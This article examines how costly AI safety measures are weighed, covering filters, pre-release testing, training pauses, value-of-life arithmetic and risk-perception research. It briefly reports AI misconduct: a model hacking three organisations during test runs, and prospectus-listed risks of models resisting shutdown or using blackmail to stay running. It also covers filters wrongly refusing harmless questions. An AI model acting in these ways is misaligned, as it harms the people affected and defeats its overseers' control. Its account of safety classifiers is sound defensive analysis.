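# How the public and AI developers judge safety measures that carry costs

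## What AI safety measures cost and what they are meant to prevent

An AI safety measure is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from answering certain questions, a week of testing before a release, better protection for the servers that hold a model, and a law that requires companies to take these steps. Nearly every measure has drawbacks, and people have to judge whether the protection is worth them.

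The cost of an AI safety measure is usually certain, comes early, and falls on someone identifiable, such as a user whose question goes unanswered or a company whose product reaches the market after a rival's. The benefit is a lower probability of some later harm. People judging the measure have to estimate that benefit, because the harm might never have happened anyway and nobody sees a harm that was prevented.

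### Hazard, risk and perceived risk

In everyday speech, people use "risk" to mean the thing that can do harm, the amount of harm it does, or how dangerous it feels. A steep staircase without a handrail is a hazard, meaning a source of danger. The risk is how likely a fall is and how bad it would be. If the chance of a fall that breaks a bone is 1 in 100 each year, and such a fall costs the household $5,000 in treatment and lost work, the expected loss (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is $50 a year. The measured hazard of a source of danger is the harm it causes, or that analysts estimate it causes, calculated as probability times severity, regardless of how people feel about it. For the staircase, that is the $50 plus the expected losses from all the other ways of getting hurt on it.

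Risk perception is a person's or group's judgement of how dangerous something is. A homeowner who has climbed her stairs daily for twenty years may think them harmless, while her sister, who once broke a hip on a similar flight, may refuse to climb the same stairs. A handrail would lower the measured hazard but might not change either opinion.

Researchers can use accident records to estimate how likely people are to be injured on a staircase. No such records exist for the most serious harms from AI, so estimates of their risk have wide margins of error, and two well-informed people can disagree about that risk without either being swayed by fear.

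### The harms in question

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the harms its models could cause in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that people could use a model to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The model itself might also resist shutdown, use blackmail to stay in operation, or break into other organisations' systems while doing a task. The company also warned that when it uses AI to build AI, a flaw in one model could pass into the next, where staff would struggle to find it.

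Companies routinely disclose long lists of risks to investors, so the length of this list is little evidence of how probable any item is. Some of the listed harms have already happened. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced in July 2026 that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A weapon built with a model's help would be far worse, and its probability is much harder to estimate.

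### The main kinds of measure and what they cost

| Measure | How it works | Main cost | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Staff or outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Delay, staff time | Company, waiting customers |
| Filters | A second program screens requests and answers and blocks some | Refusals of harmless requests, extra computing | Users, company |
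| Restricted access | Only vetted customers get a model or its strongest functions | Lost sales, legitimate users shut out | Excluded users, company |
| Monitoring | The company reviews how people use a model and closes suspicious accounts | Loss of privacy, staff time | Users, company |
| Security work | Engineers protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft | Staff, equipment, slower research | Company |
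| Delayed or paused training | The company starts its next model later | Later revenue, a smaller lead over rivals | Company, shareholders |
| Legal duties | The law requires tests, reports or waiting periods | Compliance work, public officials' time | Company, taxpayers |

How much safety testing disrupts a developer's plans depends heavily on when a concern arises. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, could help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered thorough tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than feared and released it slightly late. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025) recounts the episode, drawing on reporting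 by Bloomberg.

Filters have the best-measured drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic's researchers, reports that an improved filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less computing. A lightweight detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a closer check. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% somewhat overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues put the refusal rate of their own version of the older system at 0.073%. The larger saving was in computing, since the new system needed only 3.5% as much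 as the previous generation.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. When Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned to the market in July 2026 after a government restriction, users posted screenshots of it declining to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list open questions in cancer research. NDTV Profit collected the complaints in *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), including some from people who threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The screenshots don't show how often the model refused, but a filter that most people find tolerable can make a model nearly useless to a biologist. A notice attached to one flagged conversation described the safeguards as intentionally broad for the time being, so that Anthropic could offer stronger abilities sooner. By that account, users faced broader restrictions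 partly because of the earlier release, as well as for safety.

Restricted access reduces a company's time in the market. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Monitoring can also have a commercial cost, because it can require a company to keep records that its customers would rather it deleted. When the blogger thezvi explains Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he mentions Fable's data-retention issues, but also unpopular models and a strong competitor, so the share due to data retention is unknown.

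Security work often comes with delay. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that protect model weights better. Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also asked for laws requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies. Such laws would spread the delay over all competitors and move some of the expense to the public budget.

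### Who pays and who benefits

A company's shareholders bear the loss of any revenue it gives up. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, published by Yeni Şafak, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company conceded in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less constrained competitors. The 80% figure shows how quickly the business comes to depend on its next release, but it overstates what a delay would cost, because some customers would keep paying for the older model.

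Some of the people a safety measure harms are as hard to identify as the people it protects. If AI speeds up medical research, a pause in AI development may mean that some patients get a treatment later than they could have, and none of them will know it. Counting only the visible losses, in revenue and market position, can therefore understate the full harm of a delay.

The benefits of AI safety measures go mostly to people who have no say in the decision to adopt them. People who have never used a chatbot still benefit if nobody builds a weapon with one. Rival companies benefit too. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident with any developer's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that prevents such an incident pays the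 full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so self-interest alone may lead it to spend less on prevention than everyone affected would want.

### An invented filter

The following numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. A filter screens 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It stops 9 of those 10 and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest:

$$0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}990 \approx 50{,}000$$

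| What happens | Requests a day | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | about 9,950,000 | Nothing |
| Harmless request, refused | about 50,000 | Complaints, screenshots, cancelled subscriptions |
| Dangerous request, stopped | 9 | A refusal like any other |
| Dangerous request, answered | 1 | Nothing, unless someone does harm with the answer |

This filter is good by the usual standards. It catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses only 0.5% of harmless ones. Yet dangerous requests are so rare that only about one refusal in 5,600 is justified. About 50,000 people are wrongly refused every day, and nobody can point to a harm that the filter prevented. People do notice the wrongful refusals and the occasional miss that ends badly, and both count against the filter.

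With a better filter, one with a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%, in line with the rate in the 2026 trial, complaints would drop to 5,000 a day, which is still more than 500 for each dangerous request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine dangerous requests would have led to, and no one can determine that from the filter's own records.

### Why prevented harm stays out of sight

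Anthropic faced the same difficulty with real people in 2026, when it closed the accounts of several researchers whose work with Claude resembled research on biological weapons. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The researchers had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, but Tom's Guide stressed in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that the company does not know whether they meant harm. The same laboratory methods are also used in vaccine research, as Leong (2026) explained in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, and the company's newer models refuse such requests whatever their purpose.

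A company can know which account made a blocked request, what it asked for and when, and still be unable to claim that it prevented an attack. The person may have had a legitimate purpose, and someone who intended harm might have failed in the laboratory or found the same help elsewhere. To count prevented harms, someone would have to know what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe once the measure has blocked the request. Developers can pay testers to attack a filter and record how often they get through. These tests show how strong the filter is, but not how many real attackers it turned away or what they would have managed to do.

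A safety measure that works can look unnecessary afterwards. People who prepare well for a disaster suffer little damage, which makes the danger seem to have been small all along. Writers on emergency planning call this the preparedness paradox.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging a safety measure can err by spending on unnecessary protection or by skimping on protection that is needed. Skimping can lead to an accident, with a date, victims and an inquiry into the cause. When the protection was unnecessary, no accident happens, but the same is true when protection works. The spending is on record, but the absence of an accident doesn't show that it was wasted.

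A company that skips a safeguard may go years without the accident it would have prevented. If the safeguard would have removed a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the chance of ten years without a disaster is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, so skipping it will most likely look like a sensible saving over that decade.

Tests can sometimes show in advance whether a danger is real, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That week of testing was still not a mistake, because nobody at Anthropic knew in February 2025 what the tests would find. Imposing a restriction and later lifting it seldom provides such evidence. In June 2026 the US government put export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*. The company called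 the vulnerabilities behind the dispute minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that took a similar view, according to Fortune (2026), which added that companies use these models to find flaws in their own code. The restriction was meant to improve security, but it therefore removed some protection. The government later lifted it, and the weeks without the models left no evidence of whether anyone would have used them for an attack.

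## What a safety measure is worth by calculation

### The value of a statistical life

When a government agency considers a road or workplace safety rule, its economists put a money value on the deaths the rule would prevent. They can't know whose lives the rule would save, so they start from what people give up for a small cut in their own risk of death.

Suppose each of 10,000 workers would accept $1,000 a year less for a job in which the yearly risk of a fatal accident is lower by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies each year. The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut:

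$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{0.0001} = \$10{,}000{,}000$$

The $10 million figure describes how the workers, as a group, trade money against small risks of death. None of them has agreed to die for that amount, and a poorer group would probably accept less money for the same risk.

A person's willingness to pay for a benefit is the most she would give up to get it. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways to measure it. Economists can ask people what they would pay, which gives their stated preferences, or observe what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million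 to $16.5 million.

Analysts used to disagree far more. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy studies, 24 of which put a money value on lives. Fifteen of those counted only the earnings a person would lose by dying, a method that assigns almost no value to a pensioner's life. Where analysts chose a single figure, it ranged from $55,000 to $7 million.

### The break-even rule

Call the value of a statistical life $V$, the cut in each person's risk of death $\Delta p$, and the cost per person $c$. The cut is worth $V \times \Delta p$ to each person, so the measure pays if

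$$V \times \Delta p > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \Delta p > \frac{c}{V}$$

With a value of $10 million, a measure that costs $900 a head has to cut each person's risk of death by more than

$$\frac{\$900}{\$10{,}000{,}000} = 0.00009$$

or 9 in 100,000. In a town of 100,000 people, it would have to prevent nine deaths on average.

The $900 is roughly each American's share of 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. According to Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks the United States should spend at least that share of GDP, more than $310 billion, every year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ten years of this spending would cost $9,000 per person and would have to cut the risk of death by 90 in 100,000, or 0.09 percentage points, to be worth the money. Someone who can't say exactly how much a measure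 would reduce the risk can still ask whether it is likely to reduce it by at least that much.

### Jones's calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the coming decade at 0.3% or higher, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile. He concedes that few people think 4% was the right amount. Assuming a slightly higher mortality rate, he and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

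Jones then values a statistical life at $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it is roughly 5% of income a year. Nobody knows how to remove the whole risk, so he built a model in which spending removes only part of it.

In the model, one person stands for the whole population. She has an income $y$, spends $x$ of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline case, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. She chooses $x$ to maximise

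$$u(y - x) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, $V$ now stands for the satisfaction she can expect from the rest of her life, and $\beta$ makes later satisfaction count slightly less. She spends on safety until one more dollar would give her as much satisfaction through consumption as through a better chance of survival. The baseline case is selfish, since it leaves out the welfare of future generations.

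The result depends on how quickly the risk falls. Jones assumes a starting risk of 1%, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending equal to one full year of GDP removes half of the other half. After spending equal to $g$ years of GDP, the remaining risk in percent is therefore

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^{g}$$

The first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%. Jones has no record of past safety spending from which to estimate these numbers, so he guesses them and varies the guesses.

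With the baseline guesses, he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
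| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Halving the starting risk has the same effect on spending as halving the value of life, because the model multiplies the two. Spending falls when safety measures work badly, because they are poor value, and also when they work very well, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk.

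Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a starting risk between 0% and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective measures. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

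The result depends most on the starting risk, the share of that risk that can be removed, and the effectiveness of spending. These inputs also have the least evidence to support them. Estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than economists' estimates of the value of life, which differ by a factor of two or three.

### A check on the baseline

The baseline result fails the break-even rule. At 15.8% of $85,000, each person pays about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first $85,000 spent per person, the most productive part of the spending, lowers the risk by only 0.25 percentage points, worth $25,000.

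The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones values life at about 180 years of consumption, but his equation compares that with ten years of spending as if they were a single year. Counting all ten years makes the best level of spending zero in the baseline case. Jones used the same inputs in slides from August 2025. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is also too high.

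Jones's more modest recommendation of 1% of GDP can still be justified after this correction, but it needs stronger assumptions. Ten years of such spending add up to a tenth of one year's GDP. With his guesses about effectiveness, that lowers a 1% risk by 0.03 percentage points, short of the 0.09 needed to break even. If the starting risk is 5%, the same spending lowers it by 0.17 points, which is worth nearly twice the cost. The programme breaks even at a starting risk of about 2.7%, and below that it is worth the cost only if safety measures work better than Jones assumes.

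### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley consider much smaller sums. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They count as a global catastrophe any event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they judge that the package would lower the chance of one in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, or 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

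$$0.00055 \times 330{,}000{,}000 \approx 181{,}500 \text{ lives}$$

$$181{,}500 \times \$7 \text{ million} \approx \$1.27 \text{ trillion}$$

$$\frac{\$1.27 \text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646 \text{ billion}$$

The division in the last line is discounting, which makes a benefit count for less the later it comes. Shulman and Thornley chose unfavourable assumptions. They used the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, discounted at 7% a year, assumed that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end, and ignored every life outside the United States. Even so, the package costs about $1,200 per person and provides protection worth nearly $2,000. Their best estimate of the cut is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

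They also point out that American agencies already have to weigh costs against benefits before issuing major regulations. A government that accepted their argument would only be applying its usual method to a danger it has neglected.

Shulman and Thornley set aside only a small part of the package, up to $10 billion, for research on AI safety and governance. Most of the money goes to biological threats, so the $646 billion figure mainly concerns pandemics. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI alone is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1.5 in 100,000. A programme costing 1% of GDP would need to reduce the risk by far more.

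### From small risks to human extinction

Both calculations take a figure that economists derived from small risks and apply it to much larger ones. A worker who gives up $1,000 hardly has to change how she lives. If she had to give up $100,000, she might lose her house, so she would probably pay less than a hundred times as much for a hundred times the protection. Jones allows for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption reduces welfare more than the last. Shulman and Thornley hardly need to, because a cost of $1,200 per person is close to the sums that people actually trade against risk. The objection therefore counts mainly against very large programmes.

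The calculation also treats the death of everyone as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments act as if they valued it that way. She roughly estimates that $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,100 lives on average. The government therefore paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that would match Jones's method. If $0.75 million were the right value, a measure costing $900 per person would need to cut the risk by 120 in 100,000 instead of 9.

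Congressional spending is weak evidence of what people value, though. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that countries may hope to benefit from protection others pay for. There are also reasons to value preventing a death above the usual figure. British and American officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same should apply to deaths from famine or engineered disease. People who care about future generations will set the value higher still.

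### Expert estimates in place of accident records

Without accident records to use, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk to humanity's existence was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions how far such answers can be relied on. The wording of a question, vivid examples and overconfidence can all sway people. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who defend the use of such estimates, acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording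 changed slightly.

They reply that a decision rarely needs an exact probability. Near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology all provide some information, and it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This reply is convincing for cheap measures. To reject the $10 billion for AI research, a sceptic must believe it would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 1.5 in 100,000. The reply is much less convincing for expensive measures. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile if the risk is 5% but not if it is 1%, and well-informed people give both estimates. Some people conclude that society should decide such cases by a precautionary rule, which restricts an activity before anyone has proved it harmful.

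### How well the measures work

The effectiveness of safety spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones ran simulations in which spending a year's GDP on safety would remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk. He ends his slides by asking which strategies would work.

A measure's effect also depends on which other measures are in place. In an example Shulman and Thornley give with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, the other cuts it by only 0.25 points, so adding up their separate benefits overstates what they achieve together.

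Some measures might increase the danger. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its own AI industry, other countries might take more risks to get ahead. In that case $\Delta p$ would be negative, and the measure would fail the break-even rule even if it cost nothing.

The rule can still narrow the argument. The invented filter described earlier wrongly refuses about 50,000 requests a day. If each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the refusals cost about $18 million a year. The filter is worth that cost if it prevents about two deaths a year on average, for example by lowering the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 1 in 550,000. No test can measure so small a change, but people who disagree about the filter can argue over whether it is that useful. If each refusal costs $100 because it holds up a biologist's work, the filter has to prevent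 a hundred times as many deaths.

### The benefits that delay gives up

Jones's model of safety spending takes the arrival of advanced AI as given, so it leaves out what people would lose if AI were delayed. But many real safety measures slow AI down. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to separate safety spending from slower progress.

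Jones summarised earlier work in which he had asked what risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. They should accept a one-time risk of 33% if it falls slowly, but 2% at most if it falls faster, since a family that already lives well gains little from more possessions and loses everything if it dies. If AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, people should accept about 25% even in the second case, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do. A person who would otherwise die of cancer can reasonably run some risk for a cure.

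Those percentages compare risky AI with no AI at all. A safety measure usually postpones the benefits rather than cancelling them, so the loss is smaller. To include it, let $m$ be the extra risk of death that each person runs because treatments arrive late. The measure then pays if

$$V \times (\Delta p - m) > c$$

Suppose medicine developed with AI would lower the average person's yearly risk of death by 100 in 100,000. A safety measure that delays this medicine by a year has to cut the risk of catastrophe by the same amount to make up for the delay. If the measure also costs $900 per person, it has to cut the risk by 109 in 100,000 to be worthwhile, about twelve times the 9 in 100,000 needed without the delay.

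There are good reasons to make $m$ smaller than that. New drugs need clinical trials, so a year's delay to an AI model may delay treatments by only a few months. If one company waits while its rivals continue, medical progress may slow very little. Disease kills mostly old people, while a global catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If the patients who die waiting would have lived another 10 years and the average victim of a catastrophe another 40, then counting years of life instead of deaths reduces the 100 to 25, and the measure has to achieve 34 in 100,000. The victims of a catastrophe would also lose any extra years the new medicine would have given them.

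The lost benefits still count as a cost, and for a long industry-wide pause they could be the largest one. They hardly affect the case for paying researchers to study AI safety, because that research doesn't have to delay anything.

### What societies pay for a year of life

Economists often compare safety measures by their cost per year of life saved. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published analyses of 587 measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

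These figures seem to show that society pays very different prices for the same thing. In a later study of 185 measures, Tengs and her colleague John Graham estimated that Americans were spending $21.4 billion a year to save 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have saved 1,230,000 years, according to the National Center for Policy Analysis.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) showed that much of this spending never took place. Nine of the ten most expensive measures on the 1995 list never took effect. Regulators never even proposed the most expensive one, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the later study, the Environmental Protection Agency had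 adopted only 11. Tengs answered that firms might have taken some of the steps without a rule, but Heinzerling thought they were unlikely to take such expensive ones voluntarily.

The 1995 figures therefore show what measures would cost per year of life, and they exaggerate how much actual spending varied. Calculation influenced agencies' decisions, since they often rejected the most expensive measures because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. Real differences remain, though: by Chevalier's estimate, the US government paid about $0.75 million per life to guard against asteroids, while its transport officials value a life at $11.8 million when they write safety rules.

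Some of these differences are defensible. Heinzerling objected that Tengs and Graham counted only deaths that someone had quantified, leaving out many other benefits of a cleaner environment, and that their totals rested on disputed moral judgements about whose lives to save. A town may reasonably demand that a factory spend more per year of life saved to protect its neighbours than a clinic spends on helping smokers quit, because the neighbours never agreed to breathe the fumes.

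## How dread and unfamiliarity shape the perception of AI risk

### Voluntary and involuntary risk

How much danger people tolerate depends partly on whether they agreed to it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference. For activities such as hunting, skiing and the supply of electricity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on the activity or earned through it. He concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities people choose than from ones they can't avoid.

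Starr assumed that a society accepts any risk it has lived with for years. But people may live with a danger because they have never heard of it or can't afford to move away from it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues therefore asked people directly about acceptable risk in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The participants judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and said how much safer each would have to become before its risk was acceptable. They thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption.

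### Dread and unknown risk

The same participants rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine features, including whether people face it voluntarily, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how well scientists understand it. The researchers averaged the ratings and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features that rise and fall together. Two underlying scales, or factors, captured most of what the nine features had in common.

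Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) presents a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 features. In this research, dread is a hazard's score on features such as being catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and involuntary. Unknown risk is its score on features such as being new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. A hazard can score high on one and low on the other.

| | Low dread | High dread |
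|---|---|---|
| **High unknown risk** | Microwave ovens, saccharin | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste |
| **Low unknown risk** | Bicycles, home swimming pools | Handguns, coal mining accidents |

The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk. A hazard's score for unknown risk mattered much less. Experts' judgements had little to do with either factor and closely followed each hazard's annual death toll. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how different groups, including 15 professional risk assessors as the experts, ranked the 30 original hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

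| Hazard | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard on the list, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain their ranking. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, many of the participants expected nuclear power to cause tens of thousands of deaths. They seem to have based their ranking on that kind of year, while the experts seem to have based theirs on an average one.

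Slovic also used the two factors to explain why some small accidents have large consequences. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people understand trains and expect occasional crashes. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and enormous costs for the whole industry. People took it as a sign that engineers didn't have the technology under control and that worse accidents could follow. If Slovic is right, an early accident with an unfamiliar AI system could increase demand for safety measures out of proportion to the direct damage.

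### The affect heuristic

People tend to consider a technology useless if they consider it risky. Yet one would expect the risky technologies still in use to be fairly beneficial, because dangerous ones that bring little benefit tend to disappear. Ali Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people linked risk with uselessness most strongly where they clearly liked or disliked the technology. They proposed that people use this feeling to judge both risk and benefit. Researchers call this the affect heuristic.

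Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They wrote four short texts about each of three technologies: nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks, as either high or low. Readers who learned of high benefits tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and readers who learned of high risks tended to lower their estimate of the benefit, which suggests that people don't judge the two separately. In another experiment in the paper, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger link between the two judgements, as one would expect if feeling comes before analysis.

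Some of the readers' judgments may also have been sensible, because a technology that people find very useful has probably attracted engineers and inspectors who make it safer. Learning of its benefits can therefore be weak evidence that its risks are lower. This reasoning explains the effect of time pressure less well.

The heuristic hides the trade-offs in safety measures that carry costs, which makes decisions about them seem easier than they are. Someone who dislikes AI will tend to think that a pause prevents great harm and gives up little, while an enthusiast will tend to think the reverse.

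### Probability neglect

Strong feelings can also make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this probability neglect. The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other people answered the same question about a possible loss of $20.

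| Outcome to avoid | Typical (median) payment at a 1% chance | Typical (median) payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. The mere possibility of a shock accounted for most of what they would pay to avoid it.

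Feelings may not be the whole explanation, because Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) found a similar insensitivity to probability with outcomes that arouse little emotion. People can easily work out 1% of $20, but 1% of an object or an experience has no obvious price, so they may give up on the multiplication. Both explanations apply to human extinction from AI, which is frightening and impossible to price. A person who would support a costly measure against a 1% risk of extinction may support it just as firmly if the risk is one in a million.

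Sunstein observed in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people also make the opposite error of treating a small risk as if it were zero. Which error they make depends on whether they have a vivid picture of the bad outcome.

### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans avoided flying for months, and some drove instead, although driving kills far more people per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal road accidents in the following months with the average for the previous five years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 additional people had died on the roads by the end of 2001, and in 2006 he estimated about 1,600 additional deaths in the twelve months after the attacks. The 2006 estimate is more than six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

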